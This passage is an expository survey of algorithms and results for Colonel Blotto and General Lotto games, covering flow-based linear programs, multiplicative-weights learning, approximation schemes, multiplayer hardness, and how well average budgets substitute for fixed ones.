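No flow can be negative, a total of 1 must leave the start, and at every point in between, the flow out must equal the flow in. Any flow that meets these constraints comes from a real strategy. To recover one, the player follows a path that has flow on every arrow, subtracts the smallest flow on that path from each of its arrows, and repeats. Each round empties at least one arrow, so the strategy uses at most as many allocations as there are arrows.

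Different strategies can produce the same flow. The allocations (4, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 2) both reach height 4 after two battlefields, so playing each with probability 1/2 produces the same flow as playing (4, 0, 0, 2) and (1, 3, 2, 0) with probability 1/2 each. The difference doesn't matter because the two strategies also have the same marginals.

The program must also limit B's best reply. Let $W_i(s)$ be B's expected payoff from sending $s$ units to battlefield $i$, which is a linear function of A's flow. B's best reply is the path with the highest total payoff in B's own diagram. The linear program represents it by numbers $D_i(j)$ with $D_0(j) = 0$ and

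$$D_i(j) \ge D_{i-1}(j-s) + W_i(s) \quad \text{for all } 0 \le s \le j,$$

and it chooses A's flow to make $D_n(N_B)$ as small as possible. Minimizing pushes $D_n(N_B)$ down to exactly what B's best reply earns.

If $N$ is the larger number of units, this program has on the order of $N^2 n$ variables and constraints. For 120 units and six battlefields, the diagram has about 44,000 arrows, compared with 234 million allocations. Behnezhad and colleagues also prove that any linear program covering all such games needs at least this many constraints, up to a constant factor. They count the arrows that represent sending more than half of the units to one battlefield. There are on the order of $N^2 n$ such arrows, and no allocation can use two of them, so each needs its own constraint.

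On a dual-core computer with 8 GB of memory, the computation took 3.6 seconds for a game with 10 battlefields and 20 units each, and a little over nine minutes for one with 20 battlefields and 30 units each. The payoffs were close to those given by Roberson's formulas for divisible resources, especially when there were many units per battlefield.

Kaźmierowski calls the flow program the state of the art and extends it to games in which units cost something to obtain or send. The extension adds each player's costs to the opponent's payoff, which makes the game constant-sum without changing anyone's incentives. An extra battlefield holds the units that a player decides not to use.

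### Learning to play well

With a million units, $N^2$ is a trillion, so even the flow program becomes too large. *Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by letting two simulated players learn from repeated play.

Their players use multiplicative weights. Every option starts with the same weight. After each round, the player multiplies each option's weight by a factor that is larger the better the option would have done in that round. It then picks its next option with probability proportional to the weights. With $M$ options and payoffs between 0 and 1, after $T$ rounds the player's average payoff falls short of the best single option's by an amount on the order of

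$$\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{T}}.$$

When both players learn this way in a constant-sum game, they form a near-equilibrium if each repeats one of its own past allocations, chosen at random. Neither player could have done much better against the other's mixture than it did, so neither can gain much by changing strategy.

The formula contains only the natural logarithm of the number of options, which is about 19 for 234 million allocations. The number of rounds is therefore manageable, but storing 234 million weights is a problem. An allocation's past payoff is a sum over battlefields, so its weight is a product of one factor for each battlefield. A dynamic program can add up these products without listing them.

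Suppose a player has 2 units and three battlefields, and on each battlefield the factors for sending 0, 1 or 2 units are 1, 2 and 3. For the first two battlefields together, the total weights of all ways to place 0, 1 or 2 units are 1, 4 and 10 respectively. The player therefore sends 0, 1 or 2 units to the third battlefield with weights $1 \times 10$, $2 \times 4$ and $3 \times 1$, or probabilities 10/21, 8/21 and 3/21. The player then draws the amounts for the other two battlefields in the same way. This gives every allocation exactly the right probability and always uses the whole budget.

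Beaglehole and colleagues then shrink the table. A player never wins less by sending more units to a battlefield, so the totals in each row never fall as the number of units grows. A staircase can approximate such a row, with a number of steps that depends on $\log N$ instead of $N$. Doubling the number of units therefore adds little to the running time.

In the table, $L$ is the largest possible payoff, and the last two rows leave out logarithmic factors, apart from those shown:

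| Method | Result | Running time or size |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid method | exact equilibrium | $N^{12}n^4$ or $N^{13}n^{14}$ operations |
| Flow | exact equilibrium | linear program of size $N^2 n$ |
| Learning, any number of units | ε-equilibrium | $L^7 n^4 (\log N)^4/\varepsilon^6$ operations |
| Learning, $N$ at most on the order of $n^2$ | ε-equilibrium | $L^2 N n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations |

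### Why a fine grid doesn't solve the divisible game

The learning method can handle enormous numbers of units, but Bichler and Ghosh show that cutting the budgets into units can fail to solve a divisible game, however small the units are.

Their example has two equal battlefields and budgets of 1 and 2/3. Cut A's budget into 300 units, so that B has 200. On this grid, the following strategies form an exact equilibrium:

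- B sends 0, 100 or 200 units to battlefield 1, each with probability 1/3, and the rest to battlefield 2.
- A sends (99, 201) or (200, 100) with probability 1/3 each, and (101, 199) or (201, 99) with probability 1/6 each.

Each of A's four allocations either wins both battlefields against one of B's three allocations and splits the value against the other two, or does equally well through two ties. A therefore gets 2/3, and no other allocation does better, even one between grid points.

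B gets 1/3. To improve on this, B would like to beat 99 on battlefield 1 and 100 on battlefield 2. The table shows B's payoff from its two nearest whole-unit attempts, and from splitting the difference:

| A's allocation | Probability | B sends (99, 101) | B sends (100, 100) | B sends (99.5, 100.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (99, 201) | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (101, 199) | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (200, 100) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
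| (201, 99) | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expected payoff | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

In whole units, beating 99 and 100 takes $100 + 101 = 201$ units, one more than B has, so B can at best win one battlefield and tie the other. If resources are divisible, B has one unit left after matching both amounts and can win both battlefields by adding half a unit to each.

B can't earn more than 1/3 with any other whole-unit reply either. If B sends $y$ units to battlefield 1, A wins both battlefields whenever its amount there lies strictly between $y$ and $y + 100$. This range contains 99 for $y$ up to 98 and 200 for $y$ from 101 to 199, so in these cases A wins both battlefields at least a third of the time. When $y$ is 99, 100 or 200, A wins both with probability 1/6 and gets a tie with probability 1/3, which lowers B's payoff as much as losing both a third of the time.

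A finer grid doesn't help. If A has $3q$ units and B has $2q$, A's amounts become $q-1$, $q+1$, $2q$ and $2q+1$. For every $q$, B is one unit short of beating $q-1$ and $q$, and it gains 1/12 of the total value by bidding between the grid points.

The grid gives the correct payoff here, because B's equilibrium payoff in the divisible game is also 1/3, but it gives the wrong strategy for A. The same grid also has a good strategy for A, which is to send 75, 140 or 220 units to battlefield 1 with equal probability. However B splits its budget, even off the grid, at least one of these allocations beats it on both battlefields. But an algorithm that accepts any equilibrium on the grid could return either strategy.

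Grids work better when the budget binds only on average. In *Multiplayer General Lotto Blotto game*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024) study General Lotto with more than two players, where there is no longer a closed-form solution. They prove that an equilibrium exists by solving the game on finer and finer grids and showing that some sequence of the solutions converges to an equilibrium of the divisible game. In the example above, an average budget would let B send (100, 101) with probability 200/201 and nothing otherwise. This would earn B almost 5/12 in whole units, so A's bad strategy wouldn't be an equilibrium strategy on the grid.

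### Rounding by probability

Bichler and Ghosh's approximation scheme computes an ε-equilibrium of the divisible game for any budgets and any common values. For each player separately, it finds a strategy that keeps the opponent's best payoff close to the lowest possible level. Because the game has a value, two such strategies together form a near-equilibrium.

The scheme must first reduce the infinitely many possible amounts to finitely many. If A had a nearly optimal strategy, we could divide A's possible amounts on each battlefield, from lowest to highest, into $K$ groups of equal probability and round every amount down to the bottom of its group. Amounts in the lowest group become zero. For example, if A's amount is uniform between 0 and 0.8 and $K = 4$, A would send 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 after rounding.

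Rounding never raises an amount, so every allocation still fits the budget. For every $t$, it raises the probability that A sends at most $t$ to a battlefield by at most $1/K$. Since the battlefield values add up to 1, no reply by B can gain more than $1/K$ from the rounding, and $K$ on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough.

Rounding to a fixed grid has no such guarantee. If A always sends 0.505 to a battlefield, rounding down to a grid with steps of 0.01 changes this to 0.50, and an opponent who sends 0.502 now wins every time instead of never. Rounding by probability with $K = 100$ leaves 0.505 in place 99% of the time and replaces it with zero otherwise.

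The algorithm can't list the rounded amounts because they depend on a strategy it hasn't found yet. However, all payoffs stay the same if the amounts keep their order on each battlefield, and if every total of one amount per battlefield that was below, equal to or above a player's budget remains so. These conditions are linear, so if they have a solution, they have one in fractions whose denominators are below a known limit. The algorithm therefore allows all such fractions. There are far too many to list, because the number of digits in the limit grows roughly in proportion to $n/\varepsilon$.

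B's replies don't have to use these fractions. As in the earlier knapsack problem, B matches or just exceeds one of A's amounts on each battlefield. The algorithm represents each combination that fits B's budget by one allocation, which adds a tiny increment wherever B exceeds an amount. In the grid example, 99 and 100 add up to 199, less than 200, so one of the replies exceeds both amounts.

### Learning within a fixed budget

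Bichler and Ghosh then use multiplicative weights to find a good strategy. Running the method on whole allocations would require far too many weights, while running it on the marginals is manageable but might produce marginals that don't fit the budget. The algorithm therefore updates the marginals without a budget constraint and also picks one allocation within budget for each side in every round.

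Penalties keep the marginals consistent with the allocations picked. Suppose A's marginals give a 60% probability of sending at most 0.3 to battlefield 1, but only 40% of the allocations picked so far do so. The penalty on this difference grows, which pushes later picks towards sending at most 0.3 there and pushes the 60% probability down.

Each round has the following steps:

1. For each side, a knapsack routine picks the affordable allocation that comes close to minimizing the current penalties. It rounds the penalties to keep its table small, but it checks the budget exactly.
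2. Multiplicative weights shifts each side's marginals towards amounts that do well against the other side's marginals and reduce the penalties.
3. Multiplicative weights also shifts the penalties towards the amounts at which the marginals and the picked allocations differ most.

The player's final strategy is to choose one of the selected allocations at random. Each allocation fits the budget, and the penalties ensure that the strategy performs almost as well as the marginals that guided the selection.

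The number of rounds grows with the number of digits in the allowed fractions, not with the number of fractions. The knapsack routine and the updates both handle whole ranges of neighbouring amounts at once instead of going through the fractions one by one.

If many battlefields have very small values, the algorithm also saves time by replacing them with about $8/\varepsilon$ equal ones. To convert the result back to the original battlefields, it arranges the amounts for the equal ones as a rising staircase around a circle, gives each small battlefield an arc in proportion to its value, and rotates the arcs at random. Each small battlefield gets its arc length times the height of the lowest step on its arc. These amounts add up to at most the area under the staircase, which is the amount available.

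The algorithm also replaces $b$ with a simpler fraction, which takes more care because a tiny change in the budget can make B's payoff jump. Bichler and Ghosh show that these jumps can occur only at certain critical fractions. They choose the replacement so that no critical fraction lies between it and $b$, then adjust one player's amounts to fit the original budgets.

### What the approximation guarantees

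For every game with common values and every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the resulting strategies fit the budgets on every draw, and neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to any other allocation, on or off a grid. If each exact arithmetic operation counts as one step, computing the strategies takes on the order of

$$n + \frac{n_*^2}{\varepsilon^5}$$

steps, where $n_*$ is the smaller of $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$, and logarithmic factors are left out. Counting operations on single bits instead, the time is on the order of the length of the input plus $n_*^3/\varepsilon^6$. Drawing an allocation afterwards takes on the order of $n + \log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. The paper comes with formal proofs of the budget and equilibrium guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

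Computer scientists call this a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, because the time is polynomial in both the length of the input and $1/\varepsilon$. It isn't necessarily fast in practice. With four battlefields, going from $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to $\varepsilon = 0.01$ multiplies the second term by 100,000. The constants omitted from the formula are also large, since the learning stage works with an error scale of at most $\varepsilon/2048$.

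The scheme can approximate the payoffs in individual games that have no formula. In the earlier example with four battlefields and $b = 0.51$, simple strategies gave only bounds on B's payoff, of about 0.185 and 0.255. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs in an ε-equilibrium are within $\varepsilon$ of the value, so a run with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would give B's payoff to within 0.01.

A closed form would show how the payoff depends on $b$ and the values, including where it jumps, whereas the algorithm gives an answer for one set of numbers at a time. But some of these games have no exact equilibrium when the players split ties, so for those games an ε-equilibrium is the best any method can find.

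Bichler and Ghosh's sampler for General Lotto marginals has a running time on ordinary computers that grows only with a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. They leave open whether an algorithm for all budgets and common values can be as fast.

### More players and other payoffs

All these algorithms for Nash equilibria rely on there being two players whose payoffs add up to a constant. A can then look for a strategy that limits B's best payoff without knowing which strategy B will choose. With three players, or with payoffs that don't add up to a constant, a player's best strategy depends on which equilibrium the others are playing.

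Results from 2026 show that some of these games are PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game given as a table of payoffs. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem would give one for every problem in the class, and most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists.

*The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* shows that even approximate equilibria are hard to compute when many players value the battlefields differently and split ties equally. This holds even if every player has only three units. Each player then has relatively few possible allocations, so the difficulty must come from how the players interact. The problem is easy when each player has one unit, but it is not known whether it remains easy with two.

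The number of players in that proof grows with the size of the problem. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) shows that five players are enough if the required accuracy is finer. It also shows that the tie rule matters, because if everyone who ties for the highest amount gets the battlefield's full value, a computer can quickly find an exact equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

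In some two-player versions of the game, a battlefield's payoff rises in steps with the player's own amount and falls with the opponent's, and the two players' payoffs don't add up to a constant. These games are hard to solve even with two battlefields and four payoff levels on each. The problem becomes tractable again if the sum of the players' payoffs has a simple enough structure, meaning that its rank is fixed.

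All the games in this table use whole units:

| Players | Values or payoffs | Ties | Computing an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | common values | split equally | polynomial time, exact |
| 2 | stepped payoffs, no constant sum | part of the payoff rule | hard for polynomially small $\varepsilon$ |
| 5 | player-specific values | split equally | hard for polynomially small $\varepsilon$ |
| $p$, growing | player-specific values, 3 units each | split equally | hard for $\varepsilon = c/p$, for some constant $c$ |
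| any number | player-specific values, 1 unit each | split equally | polynomial time, exact |
| growing | common values, 1 unit each | split unequally | hard for some constant $\varepsilon$ |
| any number | player-specific values | full value to everyone who ties | polynomial time, exact |

The hardness results don't cover games with three or four players, or games in which many players share the same values and split ties equally. For divisible resources, Bichler and Ghosh list two cases as open: three players with common values, and two players with different values when the General Lotto marginals can't be combined into a strategy that always meets the budget.

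With more than two players, the learning method of Beaglehole and colleagues still runs quickly but finds only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a coordinator draws an allocation for every player, and no player can gain much by committing in advance to a fixed allocation instead. The players' allocations may depend on one another, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each player draws independently.

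## How good a substitute the expected budget is, and where each constraint fits

Because General Lotto has a formula, researchers often use it even when the budget is really fixed. The substitution doesn't change the payoffs if no battlefield is worth more than $b/2$. Otherwise it can, and when the battlefields are equally valuable, Roberson's formulas for Colonel Blotto show by how much.

### The error in the payoffs

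Suppose there are $n \ge 3$ equal battlefields and A wins ties. If $b$ is at least $2/n$, B gets $b/2$ in both games. If $b$ is between $1/(n-1)$ and $2/n$, General Lotto overstates B's payoff by

$$\frac b2 - \left(\frac2n - \frac{2}{n^2 b}\right) = \frac{(2/n - b)^2}{2b}.$$

This gap grows as $b$ falls, but it can't exceed $b/2$, because B's payoff can't be negative. That limit is $\frac{1}{2(n-1)}$ at $b = 1/(n-1)$ and lower for smaller budgets, so the gap is never more than $\frac{1}{2(n-1)}$ of the total value. The exact maximum is slightly smaller, $\frac{1}{2n}$, and occurs at $b = 1/n$, the largest fixed budget with which B wins nothing.

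So the gap is at most 5% of the total value with ten battlefields and at most 0.5% with a hundred. For any $b$, it is zero once there are $2/b$ battlefields.

A gap that is small compared with the total value can still be large compared with B's payoff. With ten battlefields:

| $b$ | B's payoff, fixed budgets | B's payoff, average budgets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1/9 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.036 |
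| 0.125 | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.023 |
| 0.15 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.008 |
| 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

Paarporn and Marden write that General Lotto is an accurate approximation for moderately large numbers of battlefields, such as ten or more. That is fair for A, whose payoff at $b = 1/9$ is 0.98 with fixed budgets and 0.944 in General Lotto, an error of less than 4%. But for B, General Lotto gives almost three times the correct payoff. If taking part reduced B's payoff by 0.03, B would compete if it relied on General Lotto, when it should stay out.

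The number of battlefields alone doesn't determine how accurate the approximation is for B. In the range where the gap formula applies, B's payoff with fixed budgets is

$$\frac b2\left[1 - \left(\frac{2}{nb} - 1\right)^2\right],$$

so the proportion of its General Lotto payoff that B loses depends only on $nb$. This is the average number of battlefields that B contests in General Lotto. B loses less than 10% if $nb$ is above about 1.52. When $b = 0.5$, four battlefields are enough for the payoffs to be identical. When $b = 0.1$, it takes 16 battlefields to get within 10%, and when $b = 0.02$ it takes 76.

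Adding battlefields also doesn't help if one of them is still worth more than half of the total value, because even a slightly stronger A can win it for certain by sending its whole budget there.

### Rescaling independent draws

Even when the payoffs are the same, a player with a fixed budget can't play the General Lotto strategy with independent draws, because the total would often exceed the budget. Vu and colleagues propose that the player still draw an amount for each battlefield independently from the General Lotto marginals, but then multiply all the amounts by the same factor so that they add up to the budget.

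The four battlefields are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and $b = 0.8$. If B draws 0.6, 0, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 1, which exceeds $b$, so B multiplies each amount by 0.8 and sends 0.48, 0, 0.24 and 0.08.

Rescaling changes the marginals. With three equal battlefields and a budget of 1, no amount should be above 2/3. But if a player draws 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, rescaling the total from 0.8 to 1 raises the first amount to 0.75. The opponent never needs to send that much, so the part above 2/3 is wasted.

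With many battlefields, high and low draws tend to cancel out, so the total is close to the budget before rescaling and the marginals barely change. For equal battlefields, the standard deviation of the total, as a share of the player's own budget, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{3n}} \;\text{ for A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac1n\left(\frac{4}{3b} - 1\right)} \;\text{ for B}.$$

| Battlefields | A | B, with $b = 0.5$ | B, with $b = 0.1$ |
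|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 41% | 111% |
| 100 | 5.8% | 13% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 4.1% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 3.5% |

A weak player's total varies more because it comes from a few large amounts and many zeros. B draws only zeros with probability $(1-b)^n$. Vu and colleagues have B send nothing in that case, but any other allocation within the budget would also work, since this probability quickly becomes negligible as $n$ grows.

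They prove that the rescaled strategies form an ε-equilibrium, where $\varepsilon$ is a share of the total value and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors. Equivalently, for a given $\varepsilon$ it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\max\left(1, \ln\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

battlefields, for some constant $C$. Going from an error of 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this number by 200. The theorem doesn't specify $C$, so it gives no figure for a game with, say, exactly 100 battlefields.

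The result requires the battlefield values, before they are scaled to sum to 1, to lie between two positive limits that don't depend on the number of battlefields. This rules out a game in which one battlefield keeps 60% of the value while the others shrink as more are added. The constant $C$ depends on these limits and on the budgets, and the error bound is larger when the values or the budgets are more unequal. The players may value the battlefields differently. If they assign the same values, each player's rescaled strategy also guarantees almost the best payoff the player can secure against any opponent.

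When the players value each battlefield the same, these conditions make an approximation unnecessary once there are enough battlefields. If no value is more than $r$ times another, no battlefield is worth more than $r/n$ of the total. Once $n$ reaches $2r/b$, every battlefield is worth at most $b/2$ of the total, and an exact strategy exists. Bichler and Ghosh's method draws from this strategy in time proportional to $n$, as rescaling does. But rescaling is much easier to program, and it works in some variants of the game for which nobody has a general exact method.

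In one such variant, the higher amount is more likely to win but not certain to. For example, a player who sends $x$ against $y$ might win with probability $x^R/(x^R + y^R)$. Vu and colleagues show that the rescaled strategies are still nearly in equilibrium if there are many battlefields and $R$ is large enough that the higher amount almost always wins.

### What each constraint describes

A general with a fixed number of troops has a fixed budget, and so does a candidate with a one-off campaign fund. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (Vu and Loiseau, 2021) also lists security and telecommunication systems with a fixed capacity. A police force with 20 officers on duty can't send out 25, even if it sent out only 15 the night before.

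A budget that holds only on average is more realistic when spending evens out, either across many battlefields or over time. In Myerson's election model, for example, each candidate makes a separate random offer to every voter. With a million voters, the standard deviation of a candidate's average offer is less than 0.06% of the budget, so the candidate meets the budget almost exactly on every draw. A candidate who had to meet it exactly could rescale the offers with hardly any effect.

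Spending can also even out over time if a player competes repeatedly and can move money between contests. Suppose a firm faces an equally strong rival in 100 separate contests, each with three equal battlefields, and has an average budget of 1 per contest. If it draws its amounts independently, its total spending averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 3.3. The firm can therefore follow the General Lotto strategy if it has a reserve or credit line worth several times its average budget per contest.

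This works only if the rival can't take advantage of a temporary shortage. If the rival sees that the firm has used up its reserve and credit, it knows the firm must bid low for a while. The contests then affect one another, so a solution for a single contest no longer describes them.

### Why use average budgets for fixed resources?

General Lotto allows deployments that a fixed force cannot make. With ten equal battlefields and $b = 1/9$, B sends up to 0.2 to a single battlefield, although its whole budget is 0.111. If B draws the amounts independently, it sends more than its whole budget to at least one battlefield about 40% of the time. Ruling out deployments that exceed the budget reduces B's payoff from 0.056 to 0.020.

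The usual defense of the expected budget is Myerson's, that the simpler game lets researchers solve more complicated models. Because the battlefields remain separate, researchers can change the rules on one without having to work out again how to fit all the amounts into the budget. General Lotto games with head starts, uncertain budgets or targets that a defender must hold jointly can all be solved, though how closely they match the fixed-budget game varies.

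### Head starts

A player may already have resources on some battlefields before the game begins. If A has a head start of $p_i$ on battlefield $i$, A wins it when $x_i + p_i$ is more than $y_i$. B then never sends a positive amount below $p_i$, because B would still lose the battlefield.

In Vu and Loiseau's version, either player can have the head start on a battlefield, and a unit of B's resources may be worth more or less there than a unit of A's. They prove that General Lotto still has an equilibrium in which both players draw their amounts independently. For fixed budgets, they find exact equilibria only in special cases, such as when all battlefields are alike. The earlier coupling criterion doesn't cover the new marginals, because these can have a gap between zero and the head start. But with many battlefields, the players can again rescale independent draws, with an error that shrinks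 like $1/\sqrt n$.

The two prices are also harder to find, because their ratio no longer determines the solution. Vu and Loiseau's algorithm searches for both at once. It goes around the edge of a rectangle of possible pairs, calculating how far each player's spending is from their budget. These two differences are the coordinates of a point. If the point circles the origin as the algorithm goes around the edge, some pair inside the rectangle balances both budgets. The algorithm then divides that rectangle into smaller ones and repeats the test until it has located the pair closely enough.

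Paarporn and Marden describe a related model in which a player chooses its own head starts by placing resources in advance, where the opponent can see them. The player does best to place them in proportion to the battlefields' values, but resources placed in advance are worth less than resources the player keeps back.

For example, suppose each player has a budget of 1 and A must place half of its budget in advance. It places $v_i/2$ on each battlefield. With the other half, A can randomize so that B wins battlefield $i$ with probability $y_i/(u v_i)$ if it sends $y_i$ between $v_i/2$ and $u v_i$, for some number $u$. To do this, A adds nothing with probability $1/(2u)$ and otherwise adds an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and $(u-\tfrac12)v_i$. These additions must average half a unit in total, so

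$$\frac{(u - \frac12)^2}{2u} = \frac12, \qquad u = 1 + \frac{\sqrt3}{2} \approx 1.866.$$

B wins at most $1/u$ of the total value with each unit it sends. B therefore gets 0.536 and A gets 0.464, whereas A would have got 0.5 by keeping everything back. If A placed its whole budget in advance, B could send slightly more than A to every battlefield on almost every draw, and A would get nothing.

### Uncertain budgets

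Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty*, study a player whose budget is randomly high or low. The player knows its own budget, while the opponent knows only the two possible amounts and their probabilities. They find that the player never does better than if it had the average of the two budgets for certain.

The player's strategies for the two budgets combine into one strategy that spends the average budget. The player could use that same strategy if it had the average budget for certain, so keeping its budget secret gives it no new options.

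But the uncertainty doesn't always hurt the player. Suppose B has a budget of 1, and A has either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. When A has 0.5, it can draw its amount on battlefield $i$ uniformly between 0 and $v_i$. When it has 1.5, it can draw uniformly between $v_i$ and $2v_i$. Overall, the amount is uniform between 0 and $2v_i$, as if A always had a budget of 1, so A's expected payoff is still 0.5.

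If A's budget is instead 0 or 2 with equal probability, A can't produce this distribution, because it must send nothing half the time. It gets nothing when its budget is 0, but it gets 0.75 when its budget is 2, so its average is 0.375.

### A defender who must hold every target

In computer security, an attacker may need only one weak point to break into a system. Suppose A, the defender, wins if it holds all $n$ targets, and B, the attacker, wins if it takes at least one. The payoff is no longer a sum over the battlefields, so it depends on the joint distribution of the amounts, not only on the marginals.

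In the General Lotto equilibrium that Paarporn and Marden report, A draws one random amount and sends it to every target, while B attacks a single target chosen at random. The game reduces to a contest over one battlefield, where A has an average of $1/n$ to spend and B has $b$. A's chance of success is therefore

$$1 - \frac{nb}{2} \;\text{ if } nb \le 1, \qquad \frac{1}{2nb} \;\text{ if } nb > 1.$$

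A's payoff here is what it would be in ordinary General Lotto if B's budget were $n$ times as large. With ten targets, A succeeds 5% of the time when B, the attacker, has the same budget, and A needs ten times B's budget to succeed half the time.

These results can differ greatly from those for fixed budgets. With ten targets and $b = 0.09$, the formula gives A a 55% chance of success. If both budgets are fixed, A can send 0.1 to every target and hold them all for certain, because B never has more than 0.09. B succeeds so often in General Lotto only because it can sometimes send up to 0.2, more than twice its budget.

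More targets don't reduce this error. With 1,000 targets and $b = 0.0009$, A's chance of success is still 55% in General Lotto and 100% with fixed budgets. When a player draws many amounts independently, the high and low ones largely cancel out, so the total is usually near the budget. Here A sends the same amount to every target and B sends everything to one target, so the amounts don't cancel out for either player.
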